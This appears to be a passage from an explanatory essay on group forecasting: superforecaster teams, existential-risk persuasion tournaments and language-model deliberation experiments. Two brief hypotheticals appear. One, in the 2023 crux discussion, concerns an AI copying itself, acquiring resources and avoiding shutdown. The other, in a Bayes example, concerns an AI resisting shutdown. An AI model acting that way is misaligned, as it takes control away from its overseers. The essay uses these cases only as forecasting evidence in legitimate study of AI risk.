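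Team members shared news articles, argued about the evidence and exchanged rationales, and their forecasts were more accurate than those of people who worked alone. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, put the gain from working in a team or a prediction market at roughly 10%. The project's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so scores on yes-or-no questions are double those on the usual scale from 0 to 1, but percentage gains are the same. If people working alone averaged 0.20 on the usual scale, a 10% gain would lower their score to 0.18.

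Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) reported in an earlier paper from the project that teamwork improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Team members therefore did more than reduce each other's overconfidence, which was rare among the project's forecasters.

Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts, including extremizing, contributed more to the project's success than teamwork did, adding 35% over a plain average. Training in probability helped about as much as teamwork. Even when some forecasters discussed their reasons in teams, the organisers could improve the forecasts a lot by adjusting the numbers afterwards.

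### What the rationales contributed

Random assignment rules out the possibility that better forecasters chose to join teams, but it doesn't show which part of teamwork helped. A team member who read a rationale might also have read a news article a colleague posted, seen that colleague's forecast, and felt obliged to do her share of the work. Mellers and colleagues found that people who spent longer on questions and updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. If teams made people work harder, the extra effort could have improved forecasts even if nobody learned from anyone else's reasoning.

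Comparing the teams with the people who saw the crowd's beliefs would control for the effect of seeing other people's numbers, but not for the effects of the articles, the extra effort or feeling accountable to colleagues.

Results from prediction markets are a reason to be careful about crediting rationales for the teams' gains. Tetlock and colleagues report that markets and teams helped by roughly the same amount, and a trader can do well in a market without reading anyone's reasons, so a gain of this size doesn't seem to require rationales. But markets also reward people for correcting a wrong price, so they may produce a similar gain in a different way.

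After the first year, the project took its most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams of their own. Some experts whom the researchers consulted expected the superforecasters to fall back towards the average, because luck had put them at the top, or to become complacent. Others thought that able people would stimulate each other. In the second year, five teams of 12 superforecasters beat the accuracy targets that the sponsor had set for the fourth year. They did not fall back towards the average, and their calibration and ability to discriminate between events improved.

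Superforecasters were better than other forecasters to begin with, knew that the project considered them exceptional, and had exceptional team-mates. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary forecasters might also have improved if someone had told them they were special. To measure what the elite teams added, the project would have needed some equally accurate people to work alone. The elite teams' average forecasts needed little extremizing, which is one sign that team members did pool information.

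### Small groups inside a large crowd

Organisers can have people talk in small groups and then average the groups' answers. In a study published in 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested this with a live audience of 5,180 people. Working alone, people first answered general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed questions in groups of five, agreed on answers, and finally gave revised individual answers. The average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of the initial individual answers. Combining the answers of four groups, or 20 people, gave a better estimate than averaging thousands of individual answers.

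This is possible because averaging removes only the errors that differ between people, while discussion can also reduce the errors they share. Suppose people guess 10 metres too low on average, and their guesses scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The expected squared error of the average of *n* guesses is 10² + 30²/*n*. For 5,000 people it is almost exactly 100, and adding more people can't bring it below 100 because the shared bias remains. Suppose also that discussion halves the bias to 5 metres and that the groups' answers have a standard deviation of 12 metres. The average of four separate groups' answers then has an expected squared error of 5² + 12²/4, or 61.

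The calculation also depends on the four groups staying separate. If one persuasive speaker had addressed them all, they might have made the same new mistake, which averaging could not have removed. How far one person's influence can spread matters here, as it did in Becker's networks, where people saw only each other's numbers.

Guillaume Dezecache and colleagues (2022) tested the small-group design on forecasts rather than on facts such as the height of a tower, and concluded that small groups predict the future better than individuals or crowds. A later study of World Cup forecasts adapted the design for language models.

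Niccolò Pescetelli and colleagues (2021) had volunteers search the news under time pressure and forecast real geopolitical events in groups of varying size and diversity. In this study, which Chen cited, diversity helped groups of about 25 and harmed groups of about five. A crowd split into small independent groups also produced better combined forecasts than an undivided crowd of similar size.

Averaging explains part of the effect of size. If *r* is again the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of *n* equally accurate forecasts has an expected squared error *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of one person. If a more varied membership lowers the correlation from 0.4 to 0.2, the error of a group of five falls from 0.52 to 0.36 times one person's, a reduction of 31%. For a group of 25, it falls from 0.42 to 0.23, a reduction of 45%. Diversity should therefore help large groups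 more, but the formula can't explain why it would harm small ones. Perhaps five people with little in common find it harder to understand each other in the time they have.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began a tournament on catastrophes that could kill much of humanity. Its organisers included Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger. They asked how likely it was that, by various dates up to 2100, AI, nuclear war, disease or other causes would drive humans extinct or kill at least 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. They also asked 45 shorter-term questions, on subjects such as AI spending and the cost of clean energy.

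The tournament's 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, though some of the organisers' summaries swap these two totals. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, nine on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general.

The forecasts went through four stages between June and October:

1. Participants gave forecasts and rationales alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, so that superforecasters worked with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts.
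3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and each side could read and answer the other.
4. The teams saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants had several reasons to take the exchange seriously. Team-mates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also advertised payments of $2,000 to $10,000 for taking part, depending on accuracy and engagement. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to pay participants, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-run questions, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. Participants wrote more than 5 million words in total.

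*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger described the results. The table gives the typical final forecasts. In the rows on AI or nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
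| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | almost the same |
| AI kills at least 10% of people | 12% | 2% |

The two groups agreed about natural causes such as asteroids, which have a long record of past events, so the experts did not simply give high numbers for every danger. The groups disagreed most about dangers without such a record, where they had to rely on arguments.

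### How far the forecasts moved

Before any discussion, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but it shrank much less in relative terms. The experts' forecast was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and still about eight times at the end.

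Both groups lowered their forecasts. If each had learned from the other, the superforecasters should have raised theirs. They ended slightly further from where the experts had begun, so all of the convergence came from the experts. Karger thought the experts might have been persuaded, but said that news during the tournament, such as growing attention to AI safety, could also have reassured them. Nobody forecast a second time without joining a discussion, so the tournament can't separate these explanations.

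Karger also doubted that the change was statistically significant. The p-value was below 0.05, but only on the assumption that participants' forecasts were independent, which is unlikely because they had spent months in the same teams.

Dropout is another problem, because about half the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If AI experts left at the same rate, only about 16 of the 32 remained. If the more worried ones were more likely to leave, a median of whoever was present could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

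The forecasts may not have been very precise. The organisers separately asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When they showed the same people the known probabilities of several rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. When they later removed the lowest example, several people just chose the lowest number left. Some had apparently been using "2%" to mean "very unlikely", and some may have used the numbers in the examples the same way. Experts and superforecasters probably had firmer views, but nobody tested them with the examples. Part of the gap between the groups could come from how people turn a feeling of small risk into a number, and arguments about AI wouldn't close that part.

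### What the discussion was like

Some of the exchanges were useful. Karger recalled people changing a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. Other exchanges were unproductive. An expert might cite the probabilities in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

Participants' accounts suggest that many had little energy left for discussion, the part that mattered most. By the time superforecasters met experts, they had been forecasting for months, and they were not required to post comments at that stage. One participant had spent about 90 minutes on a question about pandemics, but feedback from others often took more than a week to arrive, by which time this participant had forgotten the subject. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and their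 notes seemed hasty. Another participant said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. A few answers were plainly careless, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion produced little after a couple of weeks, although it went on for nearly three months. Another participant said most of the best discussions happened in the later stages. McCluskey would rather have concentrated on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human abilities, than spread the effort over 59 questions. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress in AI was another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causes.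 After he recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, that person came to think the problem might be solvable.

A participant on the other side complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their case. Both participants may have been right about the people they met. In either case, a rationale would have failed to persuade because the reader thought the writer was missing something basic.

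### A smaller and more intensive attempt

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The researchers called the project an "adversarial collaboration" because the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed.

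It lasted eight weeks and included reading, written discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The question was slightly broader than in the first tournament, covering any existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

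This time the two sides moved closer together but remained far apart. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with arguments they had heard during the project. The institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader disagreed, because the sceptics' summary omitted the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

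The institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and was most interested in those that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' forecast from 0.1% to 1%. Without one, the concerned group would worry less.

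Even this crux could do little to bring the groups together, because the sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. Their current forecast has to equal the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. If they would go up to 1% if the event happened, they must expect to go from about 0.1% to about 0.09% if it didn't. So they were 99% sure that the answer would hardly change their forecast. The institute calculated that one of the best short-term cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

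The concerned group's best cruxes were also about different things from the sceptics'. They were about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Research that settled one group's main doubts would often not change the other group's minds. Surprisingly, both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

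Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. For a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction and huge falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

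The two groups gave these dates because they had different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to go extinct rapidly. The concerned group reasoned that when a more intelligent species arrives, other species have often died out, as many large mammals did when humans spread across the continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

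### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened. The first three rows cover scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth covers gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

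| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results are evidence that the experts understood short-term AI progress better. On the Olympiad alone, they gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the four results as independent. The rapid improvement of language models probably accounts for most of each result, so together they are closer to one large forecasting error than to four separate ones.

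Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Neither group's typical member beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. It may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

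These scores don't show whether the discussion made anybody more accurate. To find out, the organisers would have had to compare each person's first and last forecasts on these questions, and Karger said too few people had given both.

The scores also don't show which group to believe about extinction. Participants who forecast the 38 questions more accurately were neither more nor less worried about the long-run risks. A person can foresee that language models will improve quickly and still doubt that they will kill everyone. Many more questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

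### Why the two sides stayed apart

Weak engagement probably explains part of the 2022 result. People were tired, the exchange was slow, and many hardly took part. It explains the 2023 result much less well, because a small group spent weeks on one question and still moved very little. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have changed their minds when 50 to 100 had not. But 2023 was an unusually hard test, because the institute had chosen people with strong and opposing views. Most of them had presumably already heard and rejected the main arguments, so hearing them again was unlikely to persuade them.

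The lack of feedback may be another reason. A forecaster in the Good Judgment Project who ignored a team-mate's warning about an election might find out within months that the team-mate was right. Nobody in the later tournament will learn so soon whether they were right about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned of this problem before the tournament began. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to study what others think, but it can't show that a whole group is mistaken.

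In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) make feedback central to their explanation. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. They point out that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The same people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

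The first of these findings doesn't necessarily show bias. Someone who thinks that AI will become dangerous only after it passes human abilities should expect ordinary events in the next two years and extraordinary ones later, even if she is unbiased. The second finding is better evidence of a problem, because it involves a mistake that can be checked. But the mistake is about other people's opinions, so it doesn't show that her own forecast of the risk is too high.

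Two people who reason perfectly can still disagree if they start from different background assumptions. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 25%. Both then read that an AI system has resisted being shut down, and both think such an event is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptic's odds go from 1:999 to 3:999, or 0.3%, and the expert's go from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. Although they interpret the evidence in the same way, the gap between their forecasts doubles from about 25 percentage points to about 50.

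Reassuring news has the opposite effect. If both learn something that is three times as likely in a world without a catastrophe as in a world with one, the expert falls from 25% to 10% and the sceptic from 0.1% to 0.03%. The gap between them shrinks from about 25 percentage points to about 10, though neither has persuaded the other. Such news would produce the kind of pattern seen in 2022, when both groups' forecasts fell and the gap in percentage points narrowed.

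An argument would need a likelihood ratio of 333 to raise the sceptic to 25%. Few arguments about the future are that strong, and a sceptic who distrusts long chains of reasoning would give any of them a ratio much closer to 1. To agree, the two sides would have to settle how to set a starting probability for something without precedent and how far to trust theory. Participants discussed both questions, but a few months of evidence about AI could hardly resolve them.

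When an argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is some evidence that it is weak. One reader of the 2023 report called it a very strong sign. This resembles Elga's view that people should give a peer's opinion equal weight. The reader also thought the concerned group had more to lose by changing its mind, since its members' work mattered enormously if they were right. But the sceptics had also failed to convince people who knew more about AI than they did, so the same reasoning counts against their arguments.

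It is also unclear who counted as a peer. The superforecasters had earned their records on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two, and the 2025 scores suggest they were slower to see how fast AI was advancing. The experts knew the field, but selection may have favoured people who were already worried. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The most dismissive superforecasters may also have stayed away, since three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

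Forecasts of 0.12% and 20% are too far apart for both to be good estimates from the same evidence, so at least one group was badly wrong. But a group can be wrong without being biased. A person can reason carefully from a poor starting assumption, and can be right to keep a forecast after hearing an argument she has already considered. To show bias, researchers would need to find that people judged the same evidence differently depending on which side it supported, or ignored a fact they had agreed would matter. The cruxes make the second test possible because participants recorded in advance how particular findings should change their forecasts, so researchers can check whether the forecasts change that way if the findings arrive.

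## What happens when language models read each other's forecasts

Many of the people who forecast existential risks hardly took part in the discussion, whereas language models read everything they are given. Experimenters can also make exact copies of one model and have the copies confer, which is impossible with people. In two recent experiments, groups of different models improved their forecasts slightly by conferring, but groups of copies did not.

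### One exchange, step by step

Suppose three models forecast whether new US unemployment claims will exceed 220,000 in a given week. Each works alone and gives a probability with a rationale. The first estimates 75%, because weekly figures fluctuate. The second estimates 88%. The third estimates 96%, because the latest figure was 247,000 and the four-week average was 235,000. The group's forecast is the median, 88%.

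Each model then receives the other two forecasts and rationales, with instructions to look for arguments it missed and decide whether they justify changing its forecast. The models revise to 86%, 90% and 94%, so the median rises to 90%.

The gap between the highest and lowest forecasts has shrunk from 21 points to 8. But the group's forecast has moved only 2 points, because the median of three forecasts depends only on the middle one. If the outer two had moved and the middle one had stayed at 88%, the group's score would not have changed. If claims do exceed 220,000, moving from 88% to 90% lowers the group's log loss by about 0.02.

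### An experiment on 202 questions

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) also found an average gain of about that size in an experiment of this design. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament for AI forecasters on the website Metaculus. The mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and the same-model groups contained three copies of one of them. In half of the conditions every model in a group received the same background information, and in the other half each received a different part of it. The information did not make forecasts significantly better.

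| Group and information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed, divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same model, shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same model, divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The scores are for the group's median forecast, so the "before" column already includes the benefit of combining three forecasts. The mixed groups' gain therefore reflects more than individuals moving towards the middle. The gain is still small, since reducing log loss from 0.501 to 0.481 is equivalent to raising the probability typically assigned to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

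Only one of the four results is statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Keeping the risk of any false positive to 5% across four tests requires a p-value below 0.0125 (0.05/4). If deliberation had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.017 or lower about 7% of the time. With Brier scores, the lowest p-value is 0.014, which also misses the threshold. The researchers state that they did not correct for multiple tests.

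The contrast between mixed groups and groups of copies is a little stronger than either result alone. When all the models had the same information, the two kinds of group differed by 0.040, or about 2.5 standard errors if we treat them as independent. When the information was divided, the difference was only about 1.1 standard errors. The contrast also depends heavily on Gemini. With shared information, groups of Gemini copies got worse by 0.052, while groups of GPT-5 and Claude copies hardly changed.

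Calibration curves, which plot how often events happened against the probabilities the groups gave, mostly overlapped before and after deliberation and showed no consistent change. With about 200 questions spread over about ten probability levels, only a large change would have been visible.

No model forecast again without seeing the others' work, so part of the gain might come from the second attempt. The same-model groups are a partial check, because they also made a second attempt, with two more rationales to read, and did not improve. No group saw forecasts without rationales, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped the mixed groups.

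### Forecasting the World Cup

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, adapted the small-group method that Navajas had earlier tried on a live audience of thousands. They put three small, cheap models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in a simulated chat room and told them to try to reach a consensus. The models wrote messages of about a sentence for up to ten rounds. They saw each other's first answers only if these came up in the chat.

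In the forecasting test, the models predicted the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup. For each event, the researchers collected 12 independent forecasts and then the consensus forecasts of four groups of models. They scored every forecast by the probability it gave to the team that the betting market Polymarket favoured. The researchers gave the models only the teams' names and the question format. The models could not search the web, and their training data ended at least ten months before the tournament.

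Of the 176 groups, 175 reached a consensus. The average of the four consensus forecasts was more accurate than the average of the 12 independent ones on 31 of the 44 events. The event-by-event figures give these averages:

| Forecast | Average probability for the favourite | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of independent forecasts | 62.9% | 0.184 |
| Average of consensus forecasts | 64.0% | 0.176 |
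| Betting market | 68.4% | 0.165 |

The market's lead over the consensus forecasts, 0.011, was larger than the improvement from deliberation, 0.008, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues take the market and the consensus forecasts to be about equally accurate, which would be impressive for models that knew nothing of the past year's football. The improvement from deliberation was significant, despite being smaller, because the consensus forecasts stayed so close to the independent ones that even a slight improvement was consistent across events. The gap between the market and the consensus forecasts varied much more from match to match, so 44 events are too few to tell whether the market's lead was luck.

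### Which of the tests to believe

The paper reports several very different p-values for the gain from deliberation. The smallest, about 2 × 10⁻⁸¹, comes from comparing thousands of averages of independent forecasts with thousands of averages of consensus forecasts. The researchers computed each average from a random sample of their pool of forecasts.

This procedure shows that the result doesn't depend on which of the collected forecasts are in the crowd. It can't show that deliberation would help with other matches, because every sample uses the same 44 outcomes. Drawing twice as many samples would lower the p-value without adding any new match outcomes.

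Another test compares each group's consensus with the average of its own members' first forecasts, and gives a p-value of 0.00006. It counts 175 groups, but they were not independent, because four groups forecast each event and shared its outcome. The test that pairs the two crowds event by event is more reliable, with 44 observations and a p-value of 0.0016. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues similarly warn that repeated draws from a model can make any true difference look arbitrarily certain, and they base their claims on paired comparisons of single items. Even the 44 events are not fully independent, since a model that underrates Spain will do so in every round that Spain reaches.

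### Information or confidence

A p-value of 0.0016 is good evidence that the consensus forecasts scored better on these matches, but it doesn't show why. Favourites won 35 of the 44 events, while the market's probabilities implied about 30. When favourites win that often, anything that raises their probabilities improves the score. In 27 of the 31 events on which deliberation did better, the favourite won and the consensus had given it a higher probability.

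Simply adding 1.1 points, the average increase after deliberation, to every favourite would have produced almost half of the improvement, even if the models had learned nothing about particular teams. Adding eight points to each independent forecast would have lowered their Brier score to 0.163, slightly better than the market's. Nobody could have known before the tournament that eight points was a good choice, but extremizing often improves an average of diverse forecasts. The experiment needs a comparison between the consensus and an extremized average of the first forecasts, which is easy to compute.

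The other half of the improvement might reflect information. Deliberation raised probabilities by an average of 1.4 points for favourites that went on to win and by only 0.1 for those that lost. But much of this difference comes from the format of the questions. Deliberation raised the favourites' probabilities by 2.7 points in the group stage, where 11 of 12 won, and by 0.6 in the knockout matches, where 24 of 32 won. The 12 group-stage questions account for about 70% of the total gain in Brier score. Among the knockout matches alone, the increase was 0.7 points for winners and 0.1 for losers, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

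### Copies, and the best model alone

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested groups of copies of the same model only on tasks other than the World Cup, mainly estimating how many plastic disks were in a jar from 14 photographs. In mixed groups, the consensus was clearly more accurate than the average of the members' first estimates, but groups of three copies showed no significant gain for any of the three models. The result was the same when the models judged whether a conference had accepted or rejected scientific papers.

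In the jar task, some models saw only the other two members' estimates and then revised their own. They improved on their first estimates, but the groups that talked did significantly better. This suggests that exchanging reasons has some benefit, although the groups that talked also had up to ten rounds to think.

One model on its own often beat the group. On the World Cup, the average of Gemini's independent forecasts was more accurate than the consensus of the mixed groups (p = 0.0095). Gemini was also the best at counting disks, but Claude was the best at judging papers. The researchers conclude that a mixed group is the safer choice, since nobody could have known in advance which model would do best. This is less persuasive for forecasting than for a new task, because someone who runs forecasting models on hundreds of questions a year will have each model's past scores and can give the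 best one more weight or use it alone.

Schneider and Schramm's data may show the same pattern. Where information was shared, groups of Claude copies had a log loss of 0.437 before deliberation, compared with 0.481 for the mixed groups after deliberation. The Claude groups answered only a third of the questions, and those may have been easier, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why copies gain so little

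Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation of why models that are alike gain nothing by reading each other's answers. They studied multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise, usually for a few rounds, and the majority answer wins. No model has to defend an assigned side.

Imagine an urn with three red balls and two blue ones, where red stands for the right answer. Draw a ball at random, then put it back together with another of the same colour. The share of red balls was 3/5. It rises to 4/6 if the ball was red and falls to 3/6 if it was blue. The expected share is

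3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5

so on average nothing changes, however often one repeats the draw. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, since it goes up and down but its expected value after the next bet is what the gambler has now.

Choi and colleagues' theory treats each model's belief as an urn of this kind. Suppose five copies of a model each start with three red balls, which stand for the right answer, and two blue. Each copy answers by drawing a ball from its own urn and putting it back. It then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching color for each. If four answers were right, every urn now has seven red balls out of ten. If only two were right, every urn has five out of ten. On average three are right, which leaves the share of red balls at 60%. A particular debate can make all five models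 more or less accurate, but before it starts there is no reason to expect either.

Voting does help. If each of five independent answers has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. After one round of debate, each model is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 67% of the time, because all five models have been influenced by the same answers, right or wrong, and their errors cancel out less well.

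The experiments broadly fit the theory. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests, from arithmetic to medical questions, for groups of five copies of the same model, where each copy read every answer.

| Model | One copy | Majority vote, no debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

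The average accuracy of the individual models barely changed from round to round. Debate looks worse for Qwen mainly because of the arithmetic test, where the vote was right 99% of the time without debate and 76% after two rounds. On the other six tests together, voting without debate and two rounds of debate were almost equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%.

### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each model's belief in the right answer must equal the average belief of the models it reads, which is true, at least on average, of copies that all read one another. In the theory, models also revise by counting answers without checking the reasoning behind them, so an answer with a good argument carries no more weight than one with a bad argument.

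The theorem shows that exchanging bare opinions among equals does not tend to lead them towards the truth. It leaves out rationales, so it doesn't prove that they are useless. Any benefit must come from something that makes right answers more influential than wrong ones. The 2026 paper *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* presents this theory alongside a rival one, in which a single answer that strongly fits the truth raises the expected accuracy of the next round. The two theories differ mainly over whether models can recognise a good answer.

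Confidence can make right answers more influential if it tracks accuracy. Suppose three of the five answers are right and are given with more confidence, so each adds two red balls to every urn, while the two wrong answers add one blue ball each. The share of red balls in every urn then rises from 60% to 69% (nine of 13). Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, that expected accuracy rises from round to round if more confident answers are more likely to be right and models weight them accordingly.

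The models needed training to state and use confidence in debate, with rewards for right answers and for confidence that matched their accuracy. Debate with confidence then beat majority voting on all eight tests for Qwen, by 0.2 to 3.9 percentage points, and on seven of them for Llama. Training explains some of the gain, since the models in the majority vote hadn't received any. But models trained only to pick the best answer from a group mostly did worse than models trained to use confidence as well.

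Zhu and colleagues also tried starting the debate with more varied answers. They drew ten answers from a model and kept five that differed as much as possible. For Qwen, this raised the chance that at least one answer was right from 79% to 91%. In their theory, more varied answers improve the debate's starting point but not what happens afterwards. In ordinary debates, the link between the variety of the first answers and the gain from debating was real but tiny, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.02.

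Like confidence, a model's own judgement of the answers it reads can improve accuracy. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), accuracy drifts upwards if a model criticises those answers and its criticism tends to favour the truth. The paper reports that training can produce this tendency.

### Why different models might gain more

When the models differ, their beliefs no longer all match the group's average, but that alone doesn't improve the group. Suppose one model's urn has four red balls out of five, another's has two out of five, and each model reads both answers. On average, the better model's chance of drawing red falls from 80% to 74% and the worse one's rises from 40% to 46%, so their mean stays at 60%. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that a suitable measure of the whole group's belief is still a martingale when its members differ.

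The group does improve if the better model is less easily swayed. If that model has 16 red balls out of 20, two more answers make less difference, so it falls only from 80% to 78%. The other model still rises to 46%, and the mean goes up to 62%. Dalkey's holdouts improved the averages of Delphi panels in the same way.

The mixed groups' gains in the two forecasting experiments therefore need an explanation of this kind. Perhaps the models that were right argued better, changed their answers less readily, or noticed errors that a copy would have repeated. Neither experiment was designed to distinguish these possibilities. Choi and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and found that debate helped slightly on medical questions (84.2% after two rounds, against 82.4% for voting) but not on school mathematics.

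Forecasts also differ from the answers in these studies because they are probabilities. A model that says 90% has already stated its confidence, and the median or mean of several probabilities preserves information that a vote discards. The theorem is a reason to expect little gain when copies of the same model confer, but it doesn't show how much a group of different models should gain on a question about next month's unemployment claims.

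### How models revise after reading the news

The urn model assumes that language models revise their forecasts in proportion to what they read. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each matching one of 203 Metaculus questions with a news item. A model forecasts before and after reading the item, and the researchers compare its revision with the change in human forecasts on Metaculus over the same period.

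The models often revised too little or in the wrong direction. When the researchers classed each revision as up, down or no real change, the models matched the human crowd in only 22% to 35% of cases, about as often as random guessing would. Their forecasts were further from the crowd's after they read the news than before. They did better when asked only which way the news pointed, and the best model was right 49% of the time. So part of the difficulty was turning a correct reading of the news into a number.

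In two related tests, giving the models all the earlier news as well as the latest item made the two larger reasoning models forecast worse, and giving the models the human crowd's forecast produced no measurable improvement.

These results are weak evidence about the best current systems. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. They gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, which can hide a revision of a few percentage points. They were judged against the crowd's movement, which may have been a response to other news, rather than against what eventually happened. Larger models do respond to other people's forecasts, as GPT-4.5 did when it copied market prices on ForecastBench. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market fairly closely. When the market's probability was close to 0% or 100%, other models rarely gave one as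 extreme.

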